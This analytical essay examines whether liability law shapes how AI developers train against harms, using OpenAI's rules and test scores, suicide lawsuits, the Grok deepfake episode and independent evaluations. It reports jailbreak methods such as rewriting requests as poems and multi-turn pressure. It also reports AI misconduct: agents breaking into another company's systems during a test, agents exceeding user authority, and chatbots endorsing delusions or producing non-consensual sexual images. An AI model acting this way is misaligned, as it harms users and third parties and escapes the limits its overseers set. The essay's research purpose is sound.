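DeepMind concentrates on misuse and misalignment. For misuse, it tests whether a model has a dangerous capability and, if so, adds security and restricts the model's use. It expects ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to deal with most mistakes, because no adversary is trying to bypass the precautions. Structural risks often need individual remedies.

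The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It discusses dependence on AI companions under systemic risks, in a part on human autonomy. Someone using these categories might therefore not consider a lonely user's attachment to a chatbot a malfunction, whereas the Raines' lawyers call it a design defect.

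Neither scheme matches the legal line. DeepMind asks whether someone intended the harm, while an American court asks what the developer should have foreseen and whether a safer design was feasible. A researcher would call the man with the thriller a clear case of misuse, but the product he used may still have been defective. DeepMind would class what happened to the man on his way to Iceland as a mistake and leave it to routine engineering, but a jury might find his claim more persuasive than the thriller writer's. A structural risk such as mass unemployment could be enormous without giving anyone a product liability claim.

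These categories could also explain patterns that look like the effect of liability. An engineer who has learned to call something misuse will think of refusals, monitoring and bans, and may never consider who would be liable for the harm.

### Copyright and suicide in OpenAI's rules

The Raines' amended complaint of October 2025 compares two of these written rules. *News Alert* (2025), a summary from the plaintiffs' side, alleges that in February 2025 OpenAI kept intellectual property under "disallowed content" but moved suicide to a section that asked only for care. The dated versions of the rules support only part of this allegation. If OpenAI had banned one and only advised caution about the other, that would be some of the best evidence for the hypothesis.

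| Rule | Where OpenAI put it | Can users override it? | OpenAI's example of a good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright, May 2024 | Its own section on respecting creators | No | Refuses to supply song lyrics |
| Self-harm, May 2024 | Information hazards | No | Refuses to describe suicide methods |
| Copyright, February 2025 | Disallowed content | No | Refuses to supply song lyrics |
| Self-harm, February 2025 | Extra care in risky situations | No | Refuses to describe methods and offers crisis support |

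OpenAI did move suicide to a milder-sounding heading, as the family says, but the rule itself did not change. In both versions the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm", and no user can switch that off. The same heading covers OpenAI's ban on helping with crimes, which is clearly more than advice to be careful. The ban on enabling self-harm also has no exception for cases where death is not imminent. *News Alert* claims that it does, but the word "imminent" comes from a neighbouring rule about preventing accidents and other dangers.

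The copyright rule required the model to respect creators' rights "while striving to be helpful to users", but still allowed it to translate text that a user pasted in.

The plaintiffs have a stronger argument about what happens after the refusal. A model that declines to supply lyrics doesn't need to do anything more. With a suicidal user, it had to refuse the dangerous information and keep talking, and OpenAI made that instruction more emphatic. In May 2024 the model "should not" change or quit the conversation, and from February 2025 it "should never" do so, according to Harrison Dupré in *OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen’s Death*. Each further message is another chance to give a wrong answer, and OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken over long interactions. The February version also ruled out exceptions for informational or historical purposes in the section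 that included copyright, but it had no such sentence for self-harm.

Before the family sued, a member of OpenAI's safety team told The New York Times that users in crisis find it jarring when the chatbot ends the conversation, so the company trained ChatGPT to continue and point them to helplines (eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). In an update to *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI presented the February revision as giving users more intellectual freedom while keeping guardrails against real harm. The family's lawyers say the real aim was to keep people using the product. Harrison Dupré asked OpenAI why it had changed the rules and whether it had consulted mental health experts about them. The company answered neither question and replied with its sympathies and a list of current safeguards.

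If ChatGPT gave Adam information about methods, as the family alleges, it broke the rule in force at the time. The failure then lay more in training and testing than in the wording of the Model Spec, and it would be useful to compare how much work OpenAI put into enforcing each rule. The family might do better to argue the case this way, because a jury could find it hard to choose between two approaches to talking to people in crisis but would have less trouble finding against a company whose product did what its own rules prohibited.

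The timing of the later changes fits more than one explanation. OpenAI released GPT-5, which it described as less flattering and less likely to foster emotional reliance, about three weeks before the Raines sued. It announced the new distress training five weeks after the suit and published the extended self-harm rule five days after the amended complaint. The lawsuit may well have sped up work already under way, but OpenAI would have had good reason to hurry even if it had faced the same headlines without a lawsuit.

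## What developers' published tests show about their priorities

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives before-and-after scores for the training it had announced on 3 October 2025 in how to respond to users in distress. It compares the default ChatGPT model of 15 August, eleven days before the Raines sued, with the model of 3 October, five weeks after the suit. By far the largest gains came on two new tests of how the model treats vulnerable users. At first sight this supports the hypothesis, because a company can hardly accuse a confused or lonely user of misuse.

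### The October 2025 scores

For each test, OpenAI gives the model a set of difficult conversations, and another language model checks whether the answers break the company's policies. A score of 0.273 means 27.3 per cent of the answers passed. The mental-health test covers users who may be experiencing delusions, psychosis or mania, and the emotional-reliance test covers unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote both tests for this update and ran the August model through them retrospectively.

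| Test | August model | October model | Change in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new) | 0.273 | 0.926 | −90% |
| Emotional reliance (new) | 0.507 | 0.976 | −95% |
| Self-harm: intent | 0.874 | 0.933 | −47% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 | −44% |
| Non-violent crime | 0.720 | 0.800 | −29% |
| Violent crime | 0.782 | 0.834 | −24% |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 | +12% |

OpenAI warns that it built the new tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the August model was bound to score poorly on them. The older tests also use hard cases, but OpenAI had presumably been training against those failures for longer. It did not report whether it trained the October model on the new test conversations.

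Other measurements OpenAI released the same day show more even improvement across categories. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimates that undesired answers in real use fell by 65 per cent for both mental health and self-harm, and by about 80 per cent for emotional reliance. Psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 answers found 39 per cent fewer undesired ones than GPT-4o gave on mental health, 52 per cent fewer on self-harm and 42 per cent fewer on emotional reliance. The reviewers agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Mental health did not improve more than self-harm on either measure, so most of the gap between them in the table probably comes from how OpenAI built the tests.

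The October model also resisted known jailbreaks better. Its failures fell by 33 to 45 per cent, depending on the subject, which is not much less than on the two self-harm tests. Users who jailbreak a model are the easiest to blame, so if OpenAI had concentrated on harms it expected to pay for, the older tests should show a wider gap between the self-harm and jailbreak improvements.

Factual accuracy got slightly worse between August and October. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.44 and the hallucination rate (how often a model makes something up) rose from 0.49 to 0.52. With that many questions, chance is unlikely to explain the whole change.

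That result fits the hypothesis, since the *Walters* ruling suggests that a one-line warning can protect a developer from some claims about false answers. A simpler explanation is that training a model to be gentler with people in distress made it a little less reliable on trivia. OpenAI also kept working on false answers. It tested its 2026 model, GPT-6 Astra, on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, and found substantially fewer errors than with the previous model.

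OpenAI's decision to write the two new tests may be better evidence of its priorities than the scores are. The company made both subjects part of the standard safety testing for later models, so a future launch team would see at once if an update worsened results on either subject.

OpenAI also estimated that, in a given week, about 0.15 per cent of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. If the percentages still held by then, about 1.35 million people a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, too many for their use of ChatGPT to count as unforeseeable.

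### Suits, headlines and safety changes

The table sets OpenAI's safety changes beside the suits, press reports and laws of the same months.

| Date | Suits, press and law | OpenAI's safety changes |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | Reports on ChatGPT's flattery and, in June, on users with delusions | Withdraws the flattering GPT-4o update |
| Early August 2025 | | Adds break reminders; launches GPT-5 and announces work on tests for distress |
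| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue | Describes plans for parental controls and trusted contacts |
| September 2025 | Federal Trade Commission questions seven chatbot companies; bereaved parents testify in the Senate | Announces age prediction; launches parental controls |
| October 2025 | California adopts a law on companion chatbots; the Raines amend their complaint | Updates the default model; publishes the scores and new rules on mania and delusions |
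| November–December 2025 | Seven more suits; Suzanne Adams's estate sues | Adds rules for under-18s; releases GPT-5.2 |
| January–February 2026 | California's law takes effect; Character.AI settles; a court coordinates 12 suits | Starts using age prediction; says trusted contacts will come soon |

Parental controls are the safeguard most likely to have resulted from the suit. The Raines asked the court to order parental controls and age verification, and OpenAI launched the parental controls about five weeks later. On the day Adam's father testified in the Senate, the company announced age prediction, which estimates from a person's behaviour whether they are under 18. The Raines also wanted ChatGPT to end conversations about self-harm automatically, but OpenAI kept its policy of continuing them. Parental controls and age checks are features of an app, and the app was the part of Character.AI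 that Judge Conway had been most willing to treat as a product.

OpenAI began its work on distress before the Raines sued. When it launched GPT-5 in early August, nearly three weeks before they filed, it noted in the system card that it was already developing better tests for mental and emotional distress. More than 170 clinicians then helped over several months by writing ideal answers, rating the safety of the model's replies and advising on the approach. OpenAI also prepared guides, which it calls taxonomies, to good and bad answers in each kind of sensitive conversation. A company would have struggled to organise all this from scratch in five weeks, although the suit could have brought the release forward.

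Lawsuits explain the training against delusions even less well. The first known suits accusing ChatGPT of feeding users' delusions came in November 2025, a month after the update that trained against that behavior. Newspapers had been covering such users since the spring, so publicity fits the order of events better, unless OpenAI's lawyers had read the same stories and expected lawsuits. They had some reason to, because *Garcia* was already under way.

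California's companion-chatbot law requires operators to have a protocol for suicidal users and lets injured people sue. It also came late, since OpenAI was already referring users to crisis lines when the governor signed it. But the bill had been before the legislature since January 2025, so developers had plenty of notice.

In a February 2026 post about both its safety work and its litigation, OpenAI promised to keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation". A defendant has good reason to write that whether or not it is true. Journalists often connect safety work with lawsuits. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reported that model's better scores on self-harm, reliance and mental health alongside the wrongful-death suit. In May 2026, Axios' *Chatbots still pose mental health risks* described lawsuits and regulators as pushing developers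 to prove their chatbots safe. The connection is plausible, but neither outlet cites anyone who made the safety decisions.

Developers that the Raines had not sued ran similar tests. The wrongful-death suits have mostly named OpenAI, Character.AI and Google. Anthropic does not allow users under 18, but *Protecting well being of users* describes how it tests its models on users in crisis, on harmless questions such as those about suicide-prevention research, and on ambiguous requests involving fiction or indirect signs of distress.

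The research organisation Transluce reported in August 2026 on more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 variants of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers. It found that newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but sometimes still struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. A lawsuit against one company can frighten its competitors, but so can headlines, and competitors also copy each other's tests.

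Liability does not easily explain MentalHealthBench, a public test that OpenAI released in September 2026 with help from more than 80 mental-health experts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), most earlier tests focused on emergencies. MentalHealthBench also includes everyday stress and difficult relationships, which seldom give anyone grounds to sue but matter a lot to people deciding whether to keep using a chatbot.

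### Biology and cyberattacks

OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release in the summer of 2026 to strengthen its protections against cyber misuse, among other risks, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). If developers chose what to train against based on their legal liability, they would probably spend little on training against requests for help with cyberattacks or biological attacks, because a court would probably put most of the fault on the criminal who asked.

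OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of the prompts in the company's cyber jailbreak test, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also gives results for biology and violence. OpenAI ran all these tests without the filters that protect the public version.

| Jailbreak test | GPT-5.6 Sol refuses | GPT-6 Astra refuses |
|---|---|---|
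| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% |

These gains are partly an effect of the test's design. OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts to get past earlier GPT models, so the prompts targeted Sol, and Astra "gets to 'move last'", as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts it. He concludes in his review, *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, that a determined person can still jailbreak Astra, though perhaps not without OpenAI's outside monitoring catching it. To check that Astra had not just learned to resist the attackers used in training, OpenAI took half the prompts from a different attacker. On the most severe biology requests written without these tricks, Sol was already safe 94.3 per cent of the time, and Astra was safe 99.8 per cent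 of the time.

Refusals are only the first layer of protection. For biology and cybersecurity, a fast classifier flags conversations on dangerous subjects, and a second model checks the answers against a list of threats and blocks the worst. Accounts that repeatedly trigger these systems can be referred to a human reviewer, who may restrict or ban them. Qualified researchers, such as a hospital's security team, can apply for wider access than anonymous users get.

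OpenAI spends money on these safeguards and loses goodwill when they block harmless requests. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested the safeguarded version of Astra with harmless requests and with requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse. Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it was meant to refuse, up from Sol's 66.2 per cent, but also refused 4.7 per cent of the harmless ones, up from 1 per cent. OpenAI used about 200,000 hours of computing on A100-equivalent chips in one measured part of its automated search for jailbreaks. At $1.50 an hour, that would cost $300,000, excluding the attackers' computing.

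OpenAI also moved quickly when SecureBio found a gap in the next model. An early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its separate filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. SecureBio (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* that it delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. The updated variant refused every request. Nobody had sued over this failure, and the public had never been exposed to it, because all the versions with full safeguards had refused throughout.

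Some of the cyber work responded to the actions of OpenAI's own agents, not to misuse. Earlier in 2026, the agents broke into another company's systems while taking a hacking test, in what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to secure its infrastructure. No user was to blame for the break-in, so the money OpenAI spent on preventing another one fits the hypothesis. The jailbreak test is better counter-evidence because it concerns people who deliberately seek forbidden help.

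### Frameworks, regulation and reputation

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules first published in December 2023, to decide how much protection a dangerous capability needs. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It applies to harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, whoever causes it.

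Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cyber. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's rules require safeguards at that level even while the model is in development, but one teenager's death could never trigger that requirement.

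Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out how the company identifies capability levels that could pose severe risks and plans protections against them. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four domains: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation. It also describes an exploratory approach to misalignment.

Regulators have since turned some of these promises into duties. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The Commission's voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, and Google added that domain to its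 framework two months later. Testing began before these rules, and OpenAI had outside experts test whether GPT-4 could help with weapons and hacking before it released the model in March 2023.

Reputation and politics also push developers this way. An attack that investigators traced to a chatbot could ruin its developer, even if a jury later put 95 per cent of the fault on the attacker. Mowshowitz notes that the White House now cares about jailbreaks, and reports that OpenAI tested Astra with the government before release. Many founders of these companies worried about catastrophic misuse long before they had customers.

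Liability could still be part of the explanation. In the spending model, a developer that expects to pay for 1 per cent of a harm spends as much as one that expects to pay for all of a harm a hundred times smaller, and a pandemic would be far more than a hundred times worse than a garage fire. However, a company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so the worst disasters add less to its expected liability than their size suggests. The biology and cyber tests therefore show that developers do not ignore everything the law calls misuse. They are weaker evidence against the claim that a developer's share of liability affects how it treats harms of ordinary size.

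The Preparedness Framework does not track ordinary violence, but Astra's gains against violence jailbreaks were close to its gains on biology. OpenAI was facing lawsuits over two shootings that year, which may explain the gains. Months of terrible publicity may also have contributed, or the same training technique may have worked on every subject.

### What the system cards cover

Developers choose what to report in a system card, so the subjects they test can be as informative as the scores. One of Anthropic's 2026 cards has separate sections on child safety, suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, political bias and election integrity. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is meant to give only essential information, and Google describes many of its safeguards elsewhere. *A roadmap for safer generative AI for young people*, for example, explains Google's classifiers for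 questions related to child safety.

| Failure | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Anthropic, 2026 cards | Google, Gemini 3 and 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Refuses 97–98% of jailbreak prompts | Capability tests | One of four severe-risk domains |
| Cyberattacks | Refuses 91.5% of jailbreak prompts | Four capability tests; malicious use of its coding agent | One of four severe-risk domains |
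| Suicide and mental health | Three tests with simulated users | 94% appropriate answers on suicide and self-harm in longer conversations (Claude Mythos Preview) | No separate score |
| Harm to minors | Six tests | Separate section | Safeguards described outside the card |
| Political and social bias | No section | Three tests | No separate score |
| Reproducing copyrighted text | No section | No section | No separate score |

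The percentages cannot be used to rank the companies, because each developer writes its own prompts and decides what counts as a pass. Even one company's scores can be hard to compare over time. Anthropic's 94 per cent was up from 64 per cent for an earlier model, but the company had changed its graders in between.

Copyright is the most surprising gap, because developers bear most of this liability themselves, so under the hypothesis it should be near the top of the list. OpenAI has trained its models against regurgitation, yet none of the 13 content categories in its October 2025 scores covers copyright, possibly because the newspapers' lawyers would learn from a published score of 0.97 that 3 per cent of the test requests had got through. A developer may therefore publish least about the failures whose liability it fears most, so the lack of a published test is weak evidence that it has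 neglected the problem.

The order in which OpenAI presents its results is another weak clue to its priorities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the seven most important points about Astra, starting with cyber and ending with high-risk conversations and users under 18. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, puts biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities near the front, whereas the Astra card put them after health and alignment. This order suits readers who want to know first how dangerous a model could be. It does not mean OpenAI had cut its work on distress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card from October, includes three sections on health and one on under-18s.

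### Scores, spending and motive

Test scores don't measure how much work a developer put into improving a model's behavior. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 had become worse in some respects at responding to users who talked about suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions its chatbot receives before every conversation, and planned to fix the training in later models. Rewriting a prompt can take an afternoon and retraining a model can take weeks, but both can improve a score by the same amount. The next version, Mythos 5.1, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic again found that the system prompt helped, but businesses that build their own products on the model may not use that prompt.

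The few published figures on effort are in different units. OpenAI reports 200,000 hours of computing for part of its jailbreak search and 170 clinicians for its work on distress. Outsiders cannot convert one into the other or tell how many engineers worked on each project. Some behaviors are also harder to train than others. A model may learn to refuse questions about viruses far more easily than it learns to notice that an excited user has not slept.

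A model can also score well on its developer's tests while outsiders consider the product unsafe. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra had improved in all six of its under-18 categories. A month later, the charity Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens, found that it failed in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). Both results can be right, because a model can improve on the previous one and still not be good enough for a 13-year-old.

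Motive is even harder to infer from a system card. A team could have written the same emotional-reliance test to protect teenagers, to protect the company from lawsuits by their parents, or to get better headlines. The families in the coordinated California suits may learn more, because they can ask the court to make OpenAI disclose its budgets and when someone first requested each test.

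## Which predictable misuses remain under-addressed

Developers' own scores reveal little about motive, so another way to test the hypothesis is to start from the harms. If the legal line shapes training, the worst gaps should be in uses that anyone could predict but that a court would mostly blame on the user. Five questions help to find them:

1. Is the use documented and common?
2. Do the developer's terms forbid it, or disclaim responsibility for it?
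3. Do developers publish a test for it?
4. Do independent tests still find failures?
5. Who would pay for the harm?

A predictable misuse is under-addressed if it is common and independent tests still find frequent failures. The legal line between defect and misuse could explain the gap if the terms of use make the user responsible and someone other than the developer would pay for the harm. Even then, it is a poor explanation if no good safeguard was available at a reasonable price.

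Even rare uses affect many people, because around half of American adults and 64 per cent of teenagers use chatbots, according to a 2026 Pew survey cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). Most of the independent tests, however, use simulated users and reach the model directly, without the filters and instructions that a consumer app may add. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, warn that nobody knows how closely such test sets resemble the way people write. The tests' failure rates show where models are weak but do not measure how often users come to harm.

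### Long conversations

On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation with ChatGPT gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first and then, many messages later, give an answer that its training was supposed to prevent. Anyone injured in a long conversation since that date can cite the statement as evidence that OpenAI foresaw the danger.

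The best independent evidence is *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), which uses 589 excerpts from the real chat histories of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. Newer models answered each of the user's messages in place of the original chatbot, and another model graded the replies. When 350 earlier messages were added to the excerpt, the rate at which the newer models failed to discourage self-harm in a user with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent.

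They also found progress. GPT-5.4 showed delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, in 15.6 per cent of its replies, compared with 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o when they ran it again. The rate in the original chatbot replies, most of which came from GPT-4o, was 86.2 per cent, but that isn't a fair comparison because the researchers had picked excerpts in which the chatbots behaved badly.

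A user can also deliberately press a model over many turns until it gives unsafe replies. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three models by having a second copy of each play a user who kept pursuing a harmful goal, either specialised medical advice or information about weapons. The models' first replies were safe 85 to 100 per cent of the time, but after about 50 replies the rate was between 15 and 44 per cent. A single automated classifier judged every reply. The models were fairly small, so the largest commercial models may do better.

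The legal line does not explain this gap well. A sincere user who talks to a chatbot for hours breaks no rule and is hard to blame, so the developer's share of liability should be relatively high. Developers also test for the problem. OpenAI simulates long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and checks every reply, not just the last. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 per cent of its longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56 per cent for Opus 4.1.

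The difficulty of the problem is a better explanation. Salmani and Lewis point out that most safety training uses short examples, and that a model's earlier concessions stay in the conversation, where they may encourage more. A developer could avoid the problem by ending every chat after 50 replies, but that would cut off programmers and novelists in the middle of their work.

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo et al., 2026) tested how 17 chatbots treat suicidal users in 2,550 scripted conversations. Every conversation included a referral to outside help, nearly always in the first reply. The simulated user then declined it up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten. California's companion-chatbot law may explain why the chatbots all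 made referrals but responded differently to refusals, since it requires a referral but does not specify what should happen when the user declines.

OpenAI's referrals predate that law, though. Clinicians have not yet worked out how persistent a chatbot should be, so developers cannot easily train towards the right answer. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating its advice but rarely asked about the user's safety after a change of subject. The Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help, but seldom referred the user to anyone else. In all five product lines with two versions to compare, the newer one gave up sooner.

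Some failures with teenagers look much easier to fix than others. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations, using scenarios written by clinicians. Adding standing instructions that said the user was 13 to 17 and explained how to keep a teenager safe cut the overall failure rate from 43.3 to 24.9 per cent. The failure rate for emotional dependence fell from 54 to 15 per cent, although many of the improved answers only partly met the standard. The failure rate for responding to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52 per cent.

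Both results come from the same models under the same law. Discouraging dependence seems easy once the developer knows the user's age, but the models still lack the skill of noticing a hint. Some models recorded their reasoning before they answered, and the researchers often found that this reasoning mentioned the warning sign but did not treat it as a risk.

### Requests disguised as fiction or schoolwork

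Some users disguise a harmful request as fiction or homework, as the man with the thriller did. Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European online-safety programme, describes tests in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, got information from ChatGPT by claiming to need it for a school presentation. When the group put the same questions to GPT-5, the share of harmful answers rose from 43 to 53 per cent. The group used only 120 questions, so chance could explain the difference. Neither figure measures how much the excuse contributed.

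*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism* (2025), by Piercosma Bisconti and colleagues, provides better evidence on that point. They automatically turned 1,200 harmful requests into verse and tried both versions on 25 models. The models gave unsafe answers to about 8 per cent of the plain requests and 43 per cent of the poems. Poems differ from thrillers, but rewriting a request as either can get past refusals that work on ordinary prose.

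Chatbots sometimes help users who make no effort to disguise a harmful purpose. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* covers another test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which posed as users planning shootings, bombings and assassinations in late 2025. Across ten chatbots, about 75 per cent of the answers gave what the group considered practical help, including some easily available information such as campus maps. Perplexity helped every time, while Claude discouraged the user in 76 per cent of its answers. Their developers face the same American liability rules, so the law cannot explain the difference.

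All the major developers prohibit such requests, and a jury would put much of the fault on an adult who lied to get an answer. It would be more lenient with a child, and the chatbot may have encouraged the lie. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that ChatGPT mentioned to Adam Raine that it could discuss suicide for a story, and that he then said he was writing one. If that is right, OpenAI would struggle to argue that the excuse was unforeseeable.

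Developers have worked on disguised requests, as GPT-6 Astra's better scores on jailbreak tests show. The remaining weakness seems to be in less catastrophic subjects such as drugs, dieting and self-harm. This pattern is consistent with the legal line shaping training, but honest and dishonest requests are also hardest to tell apart in these subjects. Many novelists write about addiction, for example, but few need a working recipe for a virus.

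### Relying on medical, legal and financial answers

Developers warn users not to rely on chatbots for professional advice, but people rely on them anyway. In a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. Some used a chatbot, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, which was no better than the control group.

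People often left out important details, and the models' suggestions mixed right answers with wrong ones. The trial used 2024 models, and newer ones may ask better questions, but it shows that a model can pass a medical test and still not help the patient. OpenAI's HealthBench tests grade a model's answers against criteria written by doctors. On the version designed for clinicians' work, OpenAI reported a score of 64.7 for Astra, up from 60.5 for the previous model. That is useful progress, but the benchmark does not measure whether a worried person makes a better decision.

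If developers were relying on warnings to limit their liability, they would have good reason to put them in the answers, where patients are most likely to see them. But in 2025, Sonali Sharma and colleagues found that the share of answers to medical questions that included a disclaimer had fallen from 26.3 per cent in 2022 to under 1 per cent. The warnings remain in the terms of service, which few people read. Developers may have dropped them from answers because users found them annoying, or because the models had become more accurate.

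Courts have not settled who is liable when a patient follows a chatbot's bad advice. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). OpenAI could point to its warnings and argue that he should have seen a doctor, and he could reply that he didn't because of ChatGPT's advice.

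The rule for lawyers is much clearer. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge sanctioned lawyers who had submitted six court decisions invented by ChatGPT and then vouched for them. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) concludes that lawyers are responsible for everything they file, whatever tool drafted it, and that the developer's liability is still unsettled. The paper also uses a very simplified mathematical model to argue that a chatbot may produce a long run of sound analysis just before it invents a case, which would make spot checks unsafe. Still, lawyers are well placed to prevent the harm because they can look up every case before filing.

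An investor who loses his savings after following a chatbot's tip has a weaker claim than an injured patient, because American product liability law, like the EU directive, generally does not cover purely financial losses. The developer's liability share for bad financial advice is therefore probably close to zero, even when the user has not misused the chatbot. OpenAI's health tests have no equally prominent counterpart for personal finance. This could be because OpenAI responds to its liability share, or because it considers a missed embolism worse than a bad investment.

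### Sexualised images of real people

The Grok episode best fits the hypothesis. From late December 2025, users found that xAI's chatbot would turn ordinary photos of people into sexualised images without their consent. The targets included celebrities, politicians and reportedly children, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*. From a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had posted on X, the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that it had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

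On 9 January 2026, xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. Five days later it announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Reuters then had nine reporters upload pictures of themselves and one another and ask Grok for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of the first 55 requests and with 29 of 43 later in January. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or very similar requests.

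In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that had found explicit images still on Grok's platform. In July, xAI sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. It was the company's first suit of this kind, and xAI was itself facing suits that blamed it for what Grok produced (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*).

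Virginia and Oregon sued Elon Musk's companies on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that the companies "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to win users for Grok and marketed a "spicy mode" designed to produce nudity. SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, replied that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that the people responsible should be prosecuted (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*).

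Both descriptions could be true, since users can commit a crime with a badly designed product. But SpaceXSI cannot plausibly argue that no better design was feasible when three competitors' chatbots refused. The people in the pictures often cannot identify who made them, and many have suffered humiliation rather than the physical injury that product liability usually covers. Before the scandal, xAI could therefore have expected to pay for only a small part of the harm.

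OpenAI and Google faced much the same law and had blocked such requests, so that low expected cost cannot be the whole explanation. If Virginia's allegations are right, xAI also saw a commercial advantage in weak safeguards, which low liability may have allowed it to pursue. xAI made its January changes amid a worldwide outcry and pressure from regulators, before any court had decided who was responsible.

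### Agents that exceed their authority

An AI agent can cause harm when the user has done nothing wrong, for example by deleting emails when asked only to suggest which ones to delete. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces 286 tasks built from 44 documented cases of this kind. Each task ran in a simulated workplace where the agent could finish the job properly, overstep its instructions, or ask the user first. Agents overstepped in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent depending on the combination of model and software.

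They overstepped 23.5 per cent of the time under everyday pressures and 17.6 per cent of the time when someone had planted malicious instructions. If developers had worked hardest on failures they could not blame on anyone else, the everyday rate should have been the lower of the two. But the everyday cases may be harder to recognise, since a malicious instruction often looks suspicious while an ambiguous request does not.

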